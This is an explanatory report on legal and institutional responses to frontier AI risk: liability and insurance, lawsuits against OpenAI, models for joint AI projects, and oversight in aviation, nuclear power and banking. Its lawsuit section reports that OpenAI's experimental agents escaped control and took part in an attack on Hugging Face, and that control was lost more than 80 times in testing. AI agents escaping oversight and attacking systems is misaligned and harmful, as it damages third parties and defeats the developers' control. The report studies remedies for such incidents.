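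American states differ on which rule applies. California generally uses joint and several liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but makes each defendant pay only its share of compensation for pain and suffering. Florida has largely abandoned joint and several liability in negligence cases.

The companies can also move the cost by contract. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. If the developer has indemnified the cloud company, then under joint and several liability the developer pays $9 billion and the cloud company pays nothing. The victims still receive $10 billion, because a contract between two companies does not reduce what either owes to outsiders.

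The software firm may in turn have agreed to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the software firm's changes. With only $1 billion, it cannot honour that promise, and under several liability the promise could reduce what the victims receive. The developer would pay them $3 billion (its own share and the cloud company's) and then claim that sum from the software firm, which already owes the victims $6 billion. If a bankruptcy court treated the two claims equally, the victims would get two-thirds of the firm's $1 billion, and their total would fall from $4 billion to about $3.7 billion.

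### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big test of a developer's responsibility for runaway agents involves a much shorter chain of organisations. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out days later, when Hugging Face told it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

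The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it endangers a considerable number of people. The second is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading users and the public about how safely it ran its tests.

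Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

California wants a court order making OpenAI end the danger and change its practices. It also wants the company to give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If 80 incidents each counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. California courts have sometimes counted misleading messages instead, which can produce far larger sums. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld penalties of $1,250 per violation,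 about $302 million in total, over the marketing of surgical mesh.

OpenAI has so far defended itself mainly in the press. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). By early December there was no sign of a formal response in court. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

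OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, so it has few others to blame. If the state struggles with this case, victims of an accident involving four organisations should expect more difficulty. The case also shows why product liability is a poor fit for accidents during development, since OpenAI had not sold these experimental models to anyone.

A victory for the state would not compensate Hugging Face, because the state is not seeking damages on its behalf. But the lawsuit could produce evidence. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted documents, and if the case goes ahead, a judge can order the company to hand over more.

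Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI on September 29 over the same attack. It alleges that people at OpenAI caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The nonprofit is suing under California's computer access law and Unfair Competition Law, and it asks for an injunction. A day earlier, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an order would pace development through a lawsuit, but it would bind only OpenAI, and its rivals could carry on.

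### Europe makes software a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is one. Under the directive, a company that sells an AI tool will be liable for harm from a defect even if the company was careful. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) compares this to the liability that a kettle maker already has. The new rules cover only products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026.

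A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Januschewsky explains that a company can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a needed security update, for as long as it controls the software. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causation once the victim has shown that it is likely.

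Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and lost or corrupted data. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, identifies data loss as one of the main changes for consumers.

Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. Liability covers the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, which can be an AI model. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer. None of them can avoid liability by contract, or reduce what it owes because an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. In the factory example, an injured neighbour could therefore recover full compensation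 from the developer if the model was defective. If the only defect came from the software firm's changes, the developer would have a good defence, and the neighbour might only be able to claim from an insolvent firm. A cloud company that only rents out computers would probably not be liable.

Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it in the course of business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the product. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because developers often discover what these models can do only after training them.

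National parliaments must turn the directive into law, and some are late. Januschewsky found on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive does not usually bind private companies by itself, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for companies and individuals to prove negligence in national courts. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Members of the European Parliament are now split over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Without such rules, a business harmed by someone else's model depends mostly on its contracts and on 27 national laws of negligence.

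### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay some of the damages that a defendant cannot. It could also make companies safer, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents will charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them.

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers might have had to pay for AI accidents they had never considered. Insurers have begun to exclude these risks. In January 2026, the American insurance data company Verisk introduced standard clauses that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services.

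Some insurers sell AI cover separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, in 2025 began covering legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs badly. These policies suit a software firm whose chatbot gives a customer wrong information, but frontier developers need far more cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 3% of the harm in the factory example.

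Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. They can cover house fires because few houses burn in the same week. A flaw in one popular model could appear in thousands of products on the same day, and an insurer would have to pay nearly all its customers at once. Insurers also have no long record of AI accidents from which to calculate premiums.

Insurance would not help OpenAI much in the California case. State law forbids insurers from covering fines, penalties or restitution in an Unfair Competition Law case that the attorney general brings. This makes the penalties a better deterrent, since OpenAI would have to pay them itself.

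### The nuclear bargain

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. Companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell enough cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

The Act requires the operator of each large reactor to buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, this second layer adds about $15.8 billion, which brings the limit on the operators' liability to about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims if the money runs out, but it has not promised to pay them in full.

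The operator's insurance also covers anyone else who may be liable, such as the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Victims can be paid without first working out which supplier was to blame, and in a serious accident the operator has to give up most of its usual defences, including the argument that it was not negligent. Because operators share the second layer of cover, each can lose money through another's carelessness, which gives them all a reason to take part in the industry's peer reviews.

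Channelling all claims to the developer and its insurers would solve much of the factory problem, because nobody would have to divide the blame before victims were paid. The nuclear industry's pool would be harder to copy, because five frontier developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion to match this second layer of cover. They would also want to know whether they must pay for harm caused by an open-weight model that a stranger had modified.

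The cap also weakens deterrence. A reactor operator isn't liable for damage beyond $16.3 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent accidents larger than that. Congress could accept this partly because a federal regulator licenses and inspects every reactor. No American regulator does that for frontier AI, and without one, a liability cap would mostly be a subsidy to developers.

### Can liability replace a regulator?

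Liability has some advantages over regulation. The developer, which knows its own models best, chooses the precautions, so a legislature does not have to foresee each danger or decide how to prevent it. Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that bad publicity from lawsuits can also deter companies more than the damages do.

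But courts are slow. The US Supreme Court did not settle the punitive damages for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill until 2008. A developer that thinks it can win the race within two years may not care much about a judgment ten years away. An injunction can come sooner, though a judge will usually want evidence of a specific danger.

Bankruptcy also limits what a developer can lose. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, which would cause $1 trillion of damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. If the developer is liable however careful it was, either disaster bankrupts it, so it does better to choose the more profitable release. Under negligence law, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find that it had taken reasonable care and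 owed nothing. This is a good argument against simply making liability stricter for the largest risks, but it relies on juries being able to recognise reasonable care in a field with few settled standards.

Courts have trouble dealing with disasters that have never happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed using punitive damages to charge developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose an accident causes $10 million of harm and shows that the developer had taken a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected loss was $1 billion, so the court would add about that much in punitive damages. But the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which here means less than $100 million. The court would also need a basis for the one-in-a-thousand estimate, and experts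 might disagree by a factor of a hundred.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported a bipartisan push by US senators to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Tougher penalties would give them more reason to be careful, but could also worsen a problem that Ramakrishnan considers especially disturbing. A developer that looks for dangers in its own model creates evidence that a plaintiff can use to prove it knew about them, so the legally safest course may be not to look, or not to write down what it finds. He therefore thinks that liability alone is partly perverse, and that government bodies or neutral experts must check that developers investigate the risks properly. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report the results, which stops those developers from protecting themselves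 by staying ignorant.

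## Which legal forms have let many parties build one large system?

Regulators and courts usually deal with an AI model that somebody has already built or is building, but states or companies that want to build one together must first agree on who pays, who decides and who owns the result. The participants in Intelsat (satellites), CERN (particle physics), ITER (fusion) and SEMATECH (chip manufacturing) settled these questions using a different legal form in each case.

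### Intelsat and votes weighted by use

In the early 1960s the United States could have built an international satellite telephone system by itself. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was already planning one that would mainly have served the busy routes between America and Europe. The US government wanted a system that also reached developing countries, partly to win them over in the Cold War, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

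In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a public mandate to work with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Intelsat owned the satellites and COMSAT managed them. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to all inventions and technical data. COMSAT bought the satellites from outside companies, and firms from member countries won contracts only if their price and quality were competitive.

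Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 72.6% in all. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 points. Those three countries could then supply it, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

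Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the signing. COMSAT had ordered it before the agreements existed, so the legal form only partly explains that speed. By 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The Americans got this speed by promising to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40% of the votes however much it used the system, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. Then regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business, and the end of the Cold War removed Washington's political reason for supporting it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

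### CERN and contributions by national income

In 1953, twelve European states signed the convention that established CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Members pay in proportion to their average net national income over recent years. If CERN's budget is 1.2 billion Swiss francs, a state with 20% of the members' combined income pays 240 million and a state with 1% pays 12 million. Each state has one vote on the governing council, although some decisions need more than a simple majority.

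CERN's members pay mostly in cash, so its management can hire staff and buy what the laboratory needs. CERN owns the accelerators, while hundreds of universities and institutes build the detectors that record the collisions. They divide that work in memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. A university that breaks its promise risks its reputation and its place in the experiment, and this has generally been enough to make universities keep their promises.

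CERN's convention forbids work for military purposes and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its scientists had invented. Its first accelerator started in 1957. The Large Hadron Collider was late and over budget, but it made possible the discovery of the Higgs boson, which CERN's physicists announced in 2012.

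### ITER and contributions in kind

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed its founding agreement in November 2006. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, published by the IAEA, could take effect only after all seven had ratified it.

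The ITER Council must decide a list of major issues unanimously. On most others, it seeks consensus and, if that fails, holds a vote weighted by contribution, under the clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1% each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NucNet reports that nine-tenths of the contributions are in kind, with members delivering finished components, systems or buildings rather than money.

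Each ITER member receives a fixed credit for a component, whatever it costs to make. Governments liked this arrangement because the spending and the manufacturing experience stayed at home. But the parts have to fit together. Europe and South Korea, for example, divided the manufacture of the nine steel sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel. If a sector arrives late or badly made, ITER's director-general cannot order another directly, because a member's own agency holds the contract.

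According to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*, the original plan was to spend €5.9 billion and start the ITER reactor in 2016. By 2016 the estimated cost was about €20 billion. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that under the schedule ITER's management proposed in 2024, research would start in 2034, and experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs for its main goal, would follow in 2039.

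There is no agreed figure for ITER's total cost. The European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion in October 2025. Dividing this by Europe's 45.6% share would give about €57 billion for the whole project, but costs differ greatly between members. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* reported an earlier estimate of €18–22 billion, or €44 billion if every member's costs matched those of the United States. In a draft document, ITER called the higher figure "highly inaccurate".

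The delays had causes other than the legal form. ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) also attributes them to the pandemic, the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind parts, poor quality control and optimistic planning. The new schedule is less of a setback than the 2034 start date makes it seem, because the machine will be more complete when it starts. It should reach full magnetic energy in 2036, about three years later than in the 2016 plan. Assembly has also improved. In July 2026 ITER installed the sixth of nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

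Contributions in kind also make it hard to remove a member. Russian factories make parts of ITER's reactor, and ITER's founding agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* reported in September 2026 that Russia still has a role in the project despite EU sanctions. CERN, by contrast, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia was never a member of CERN, so the council only had to let agreements expire.

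### SEMATECH and what rivals would share

SEMATECH was a research consortium that needed no treaty. Fourteen American chip companies formed it in 1987 because Japanese manufacturers were taking their customers. Congress let the Pentagon contribute up to $100 million a year if the companies matched it, and federal support eventually totalled about $850 million. The companies controlled the research programme through the board. Government officials attended board meetings, but Congress had limited the Pentagon's power to change the programme.

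Each company paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. A firm with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Small companies complained about this, and few joined.

SEMATECH's members also had to decide what they could safely tell their competitors. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled early confusion about the consortium's purpose. Some companies expected it to give them the next generation of chip technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily on production lines and achieved little at first, partly because it had no full-time leader.

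GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the members found work they could do together. They shared "precompetitive" information about manufacturing processes and equipment, and competed on the chips themselves. The companies often discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets. In 1989 they moved much of the budget to helping American equipment makers, which was a safer subject for rivals because they all bought such machines and wanted better ones.

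At first, members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's discoveries for two years, after which any American firm could license them cheaply. Members later dropped this restriction. Three companies left in 1992 and 1993, unhappy about the grants to equipment makers.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members of Sematech with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each firm's usual research spending, its age and conditions in the industry each year. They estimated that members spent about 1.4 percentage points less of their sales on research than they would have without joining. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the reduction that year was about $300 million, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

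Irwin and Klenow thought the companies had saved money by no longer duplicating each other's work. But their sample included only six of the fourteen members, and because companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from non-members in ways the adjustments missed. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, repeated the analysis with more firms and also found a modest reduction in spending, but argued that the analysis could not show what kind of research SEMATECH did or whether the subsidy was justified. They found it more telling that members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996.

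If AI developers pooled research in this way, they could obtain the same knowledge more cheaply and use the savings to compete, so lower spending would not necessarily mean slower progress. SEMATECH did not limit what its members did elsewhere.

### What the projects had in common

Intelsat, CERN and eventually SEMATECH gave their members something useful that each would have struggled to get alone. Each organisation also had a manager who could spend money without asking every member to do its part. ITER's director-general had much less control.

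| | What members wanted | Who could act for them | Secrecy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Telephone and television links | COMSAT, which bought the satellites | Armed forces built separate systems | First launch in eight months |
| CERN | Accelerators too expensive for most states | Management with a cash budget | Published results | Running since 1957 |
| ITER | Knowledge for future power stations | Director-general who relies on members' agencies | Few military secrets | Start now 18 years late |
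| SEMATECH | Better manufacturing equipment | Weak management at first, then stronger | Members kept their chip designs private | Slow start, lasting support |

Four cases cannot prove much, especially since all four projects survived long enough to become well known. U.S. Memories is an example of a project that failed early. Seven American companies announced it in 1989 to make memory chips together, because chips were scarce and expensive. Prices then fell, computer makers no longer needed a joint supplier, and the plan collapsed in January 1990. This supports the idea that members must keep needing the product.

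ITER fits this pattern less well. Its members share a goal and have few military secrets to protect from one another, yet it has had the worst delays. Dividing the work among seven members probably made the delays worse, but ITER is also attempting something far harder than Intelsat did. Intelsat's first satellite used technology that American companies already had.

Intelsat does not fit perfectly either, because satellites had considerable military value, and the US Defense Department influenced the choice of orbit. The project could still work because the armed forces built their own systems for classified messages and left the commercial one to Intelsat. AI developers could not separate the two uses so easily, since the same model may both write business software and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

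### Public AI projects that already exist

The EU has a legal form for building supercomputers with national governments. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to set up joint undertakings for research. In 2018 EU governments used this article to create EuroHPC, a body based in Luxembourg, without negotiating a new treaty. The EU has half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, and the participating states share the other half. EuroHPC owns or part-owns the supercomputers, and national centres host and run them. The most powerful is Jupiter, in Germany, with about 24,000 AI chips.

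The planned AI gigafactories would be several times larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Governments amended EuroHPC's rules in January 2026 to let it support them. The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment if the participating states at least match it. For equipment costing €4 billion, the EU and the states might each pay €680 million, and private investors the remaining €2.64 billion.

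Investors on that scale will expect to control much of the computing time. A gigafactory would therefore be a shared data centre where different customers train separate models. European partners could use it to build one model jointly, but they would still need an agreement about the model itself, as the members of the OpenEuroLLM consortium do now.

In the United States, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and train AI models for research on subjects such as fusion and new materials. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The president did not need a new statute because federal laboratories already had authority to do research with companies.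 However, Congress still has to fund the work, and a later president could cancel the order.

The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission itself, whereas ITER's director-general depends on governments to deliver the parts. But each company deals separately with the department, and none has to contribute its best general-purpose model or stop developing its own models. The mission pools public computers and data to speed up science, but does not unite the frontier developers in one project.

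### Proposals for one international project

Some supporters of a "CERN for AI" want a public laboratory where European academics can use the kind of computers that companies have. Others want the laboratory to train frontier models and study how to make them safe. The European Commission began a small pilot called RAISE in November 2025, with €107 million to connect researchers, data and computers.

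The EU could create a much larger laboratory as a joint undertaking under Article 187. Countries outside the EU could join by agreement, as Britain has joined EuroHPC. CERN could not take on the task without amending its convention, which limits it to fundamental research in particle physics and related work, and every member would have to accept the amendment. A worldwide laboratory that states owned together, with its own legal immunities, would need a new treaty.

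CERN's duty to publish would also be a problem for a CERN for AI. Physicists can safely publish measurements of the Higgs boson, but a laboratory that published the weights of a dangerous model could not get them back. A CERN for AI would need to keep some results secret, and its members would have to trust whoever decided which ones.

Forethought, a research nonprofit, wants governments to consider Intelsat alongside CERN as a model, because it expects AGI to be used mainly for commercial purposes. A few allied governments could sign an interim agreement, give the United States the most votes and leave harder questions for later. Congress might charter a company like COMSAT by ordinary statute, but other governments would need a new international agreement to gain binding rights in the project. The United States joined Intelsat in 1964 by executive agreement, which did not need the two-thirds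 Senate vote required for treaties. A president might be able to do the same for AI, at least if Congress had authorised the project. Forethought considers Intelsat a promising design if governments build AGI together, but does not claim that they should.

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that had a monopoly on developing AGI and kept the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it, with votes linked to their shares. The United States would hold 52%, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar monopoly in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, with a worldwide ban on other advanced training.

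No existing body could impose such a monopoly. Governments would need a treaty to create the project and national laws to stop everyone else, and the treaty would not bind countries that refused to join. If the US government took over a company's models or data centres, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes an alternative in which private companies would continue to develop AI, investors around the world would own shares in them, and governments would set rules for responsible development. The paper describes this as more practical than a project modelled on CERN or Intelsat, particularly if AGI arrives soon. Existing company and securities law could govern much of this arrangement, which would depend much less on new treaties. Profits would be spread more widely, but rival companies would still be racing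 unless governments added rules to slow them.

| Project or proposal | What the partners would pool | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC and the gigafactories | Computers | Existing EU regulation |
| Genesis Mission | Federal computers and data, with companies' help | Existing executive order and research laws |
| European CERN for AI | Researchers, computers and perhaps models | New EU regulation under Article 187 |
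| Worldwide CERN for AI | The same, among more states | New treaty |
| Intelsat-style project | Capital, computers and models | New international agreement, probably with a US statute |
| Monopoly on frontier training | All of the most advanced development | New treaty and national bans |
| Wide international shareholding | Private capital | Mostly existing company and securities law |

### Would a joint project be safer?

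A monopoly would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. MacAskill replies that without an international project, one company or government might end up with the same power and fewer checks. Votes alone may not provide those checks. A country with 52% of the votes could win every ordinary decision, so its allies would need important decisions to require a larger majority, as at Intelsat. Even then, a government with all the data centres on its territory could seize them and ignore the vote. MacAskill would therefore divide control over the computers and the model weights among members, which would help if no country could run the model alone.

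Sharing the weights would also increase the risk of theft. Suppose ten members each keep a copy, and thieves have a 2% chance of stealing each copy in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Keeping the weights at one site with a 5% risk would be much safer. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a few founding members, perhaps the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and less access to others. That would reduce the risk of theft, but access to technology was one of the main reasons European countries joined Intelsat. An AI project that kept the technology from most members would have to offer them something else, such as a share of the profits or a guaranteed supply of computing power.

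The leading companies would also have little reason to join. Anthropic alone has committed at least $542 billion to computing and infrastructure, about eighteen times Europe's expected bill for ITER. Congress faced a smaller version of this problem with AT&T. It reserved half of COMSAT's shares for AT&T and other communications companies and gave them six of the fifteen seats on the board. A government could offer AI developers shares in a joint project on similar terms. But AT&T needed the government's rockets to reach orbit, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can rent computers from private suppliers. Forethought expects governments to gain influence as AI needs more energy and matters more to their armed forces.

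Critics also worry that a joint project would speed up the race. If existing developers carried on as before, the project would be one more competitor, backed by public money. Any savings from shared research could also make its members faster. MacAskill answers that the project's monopoly would let it slow down and spend time on alignment without losing to a rival. This works only while outsiders stay well behind. Intelsat's Soviet competitor did not launch until 1971 and remained small, but Amodei estimates that Chinese AI developers are rarely more than a year behind American ones.

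## How do aviation, nuclear power, banking and electricity police their operators?

The leading AI companies build their models separately and have little reason to merge their projects, so common safety rules would have to bind independent firms. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators, banks and electricity companies have worked under such rules for decades. Each industry has had a serious failure that exposed weaknesses in its rules.

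### Aircraft need approval before they carry passengers

In the United States, a new airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The manufacturer and the agency first settle which rules apply, and the manufacturer then shows through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. The factory needs a separate approval, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate.

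Aviation rules require that a failure that could destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance treats as about one in a billion per flight hour. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 15 million hours, and a failure at that rate would happen about once in 67 years. That is too rare to test for directly, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and add backups where necessary. Software doesn't wear out like a part, so a standard called DO-178 governs how companies write it and requires a traceable record of the work. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes that standard as the product of decades of expert consensus and refinement.

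The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to judge compliance on its behalf. They know the aircraft best, but the manufacturer pays them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the FAA had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but some of the FAA specialists responsible did not learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

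In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash, but many other countries had already done so. The FAA's grounding lasted 20 months.

Congress passed a law in 2020 that limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each new MAX, and began to return part of that job only in 2025. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. The FAA responded by capping production at 38 aircraft a month, and did not allow 42 until October 2025. The cap is a rare precedent for pacing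 because it limited how fast a company could expand until its quality control improved. But it applied to copies of an existing design, and did not stop Boeing from developing a better one.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission stations inspectors at every plant and can fine the operator or order it to shut the reactor down.

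The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed that this was not enough. A valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Much the same fault had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there recognised it in time, but nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

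Later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. INPO describes its work in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial plant is a member. INPO has about 375 staff, some on loan from the industry, and it expected to borrow another 650 people from power companies for short visits in 2025.

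A team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) watches a plant's staff at work and judges them against standards that often go beyond the law. The company receives a confidential written report and overall score, and INPO checks that it corrects the problems. If the company does not respond, INPO can approach its chief executive and then its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership.

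Suspension from INPO is a serious threat because it puts a plant owner's insurance at risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that an owner must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. The policy covers damage to the owner's plant, while the Price-Anderson Act deals with harm to the public. INPO sends its reports to the insurer, and a poor evaluation can raise the premium.

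American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since the 1980s. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% in more recent years. Over the same period, the average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) now reports a median above 93% on a similar measure of output.

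INPO's members also save money. Its budget of about $110 million is roughly $1.2 million a year for each of the country's 95 or so reactors. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). A reactor that avoids one extra shutdown every eight years therefore covers its share of the budget.

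INPO was not the only reason nuclear plants produced more electricity. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling electricity in competitive markets and bringing plants under fewer owners had raised output by about 10%. Both INPO's peer reviews and the NRC missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

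### Bank examiners who saw the problems

Federal agencies assign teams of examiners to the largest American banks all year, and some examiners have desks inside the bank. They read internal reports, meet managers and compare one bank with another. When they find a weakness, they can lower the bank's rating, begin enforcement, or issue a formal finding that requires the bank to fix it. Anthropic has compared METR's embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, so the failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a useful warning for embedded evaluation of AI developers.

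Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their cash, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

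Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses before it failed. At the time of its failure, the bank had 31 open warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's (2023) announcement of a review of its own conduct. Six of them dated from November 2021 and concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, but the supervisors kept rating this ability satisfactory. They also noticed problems with interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

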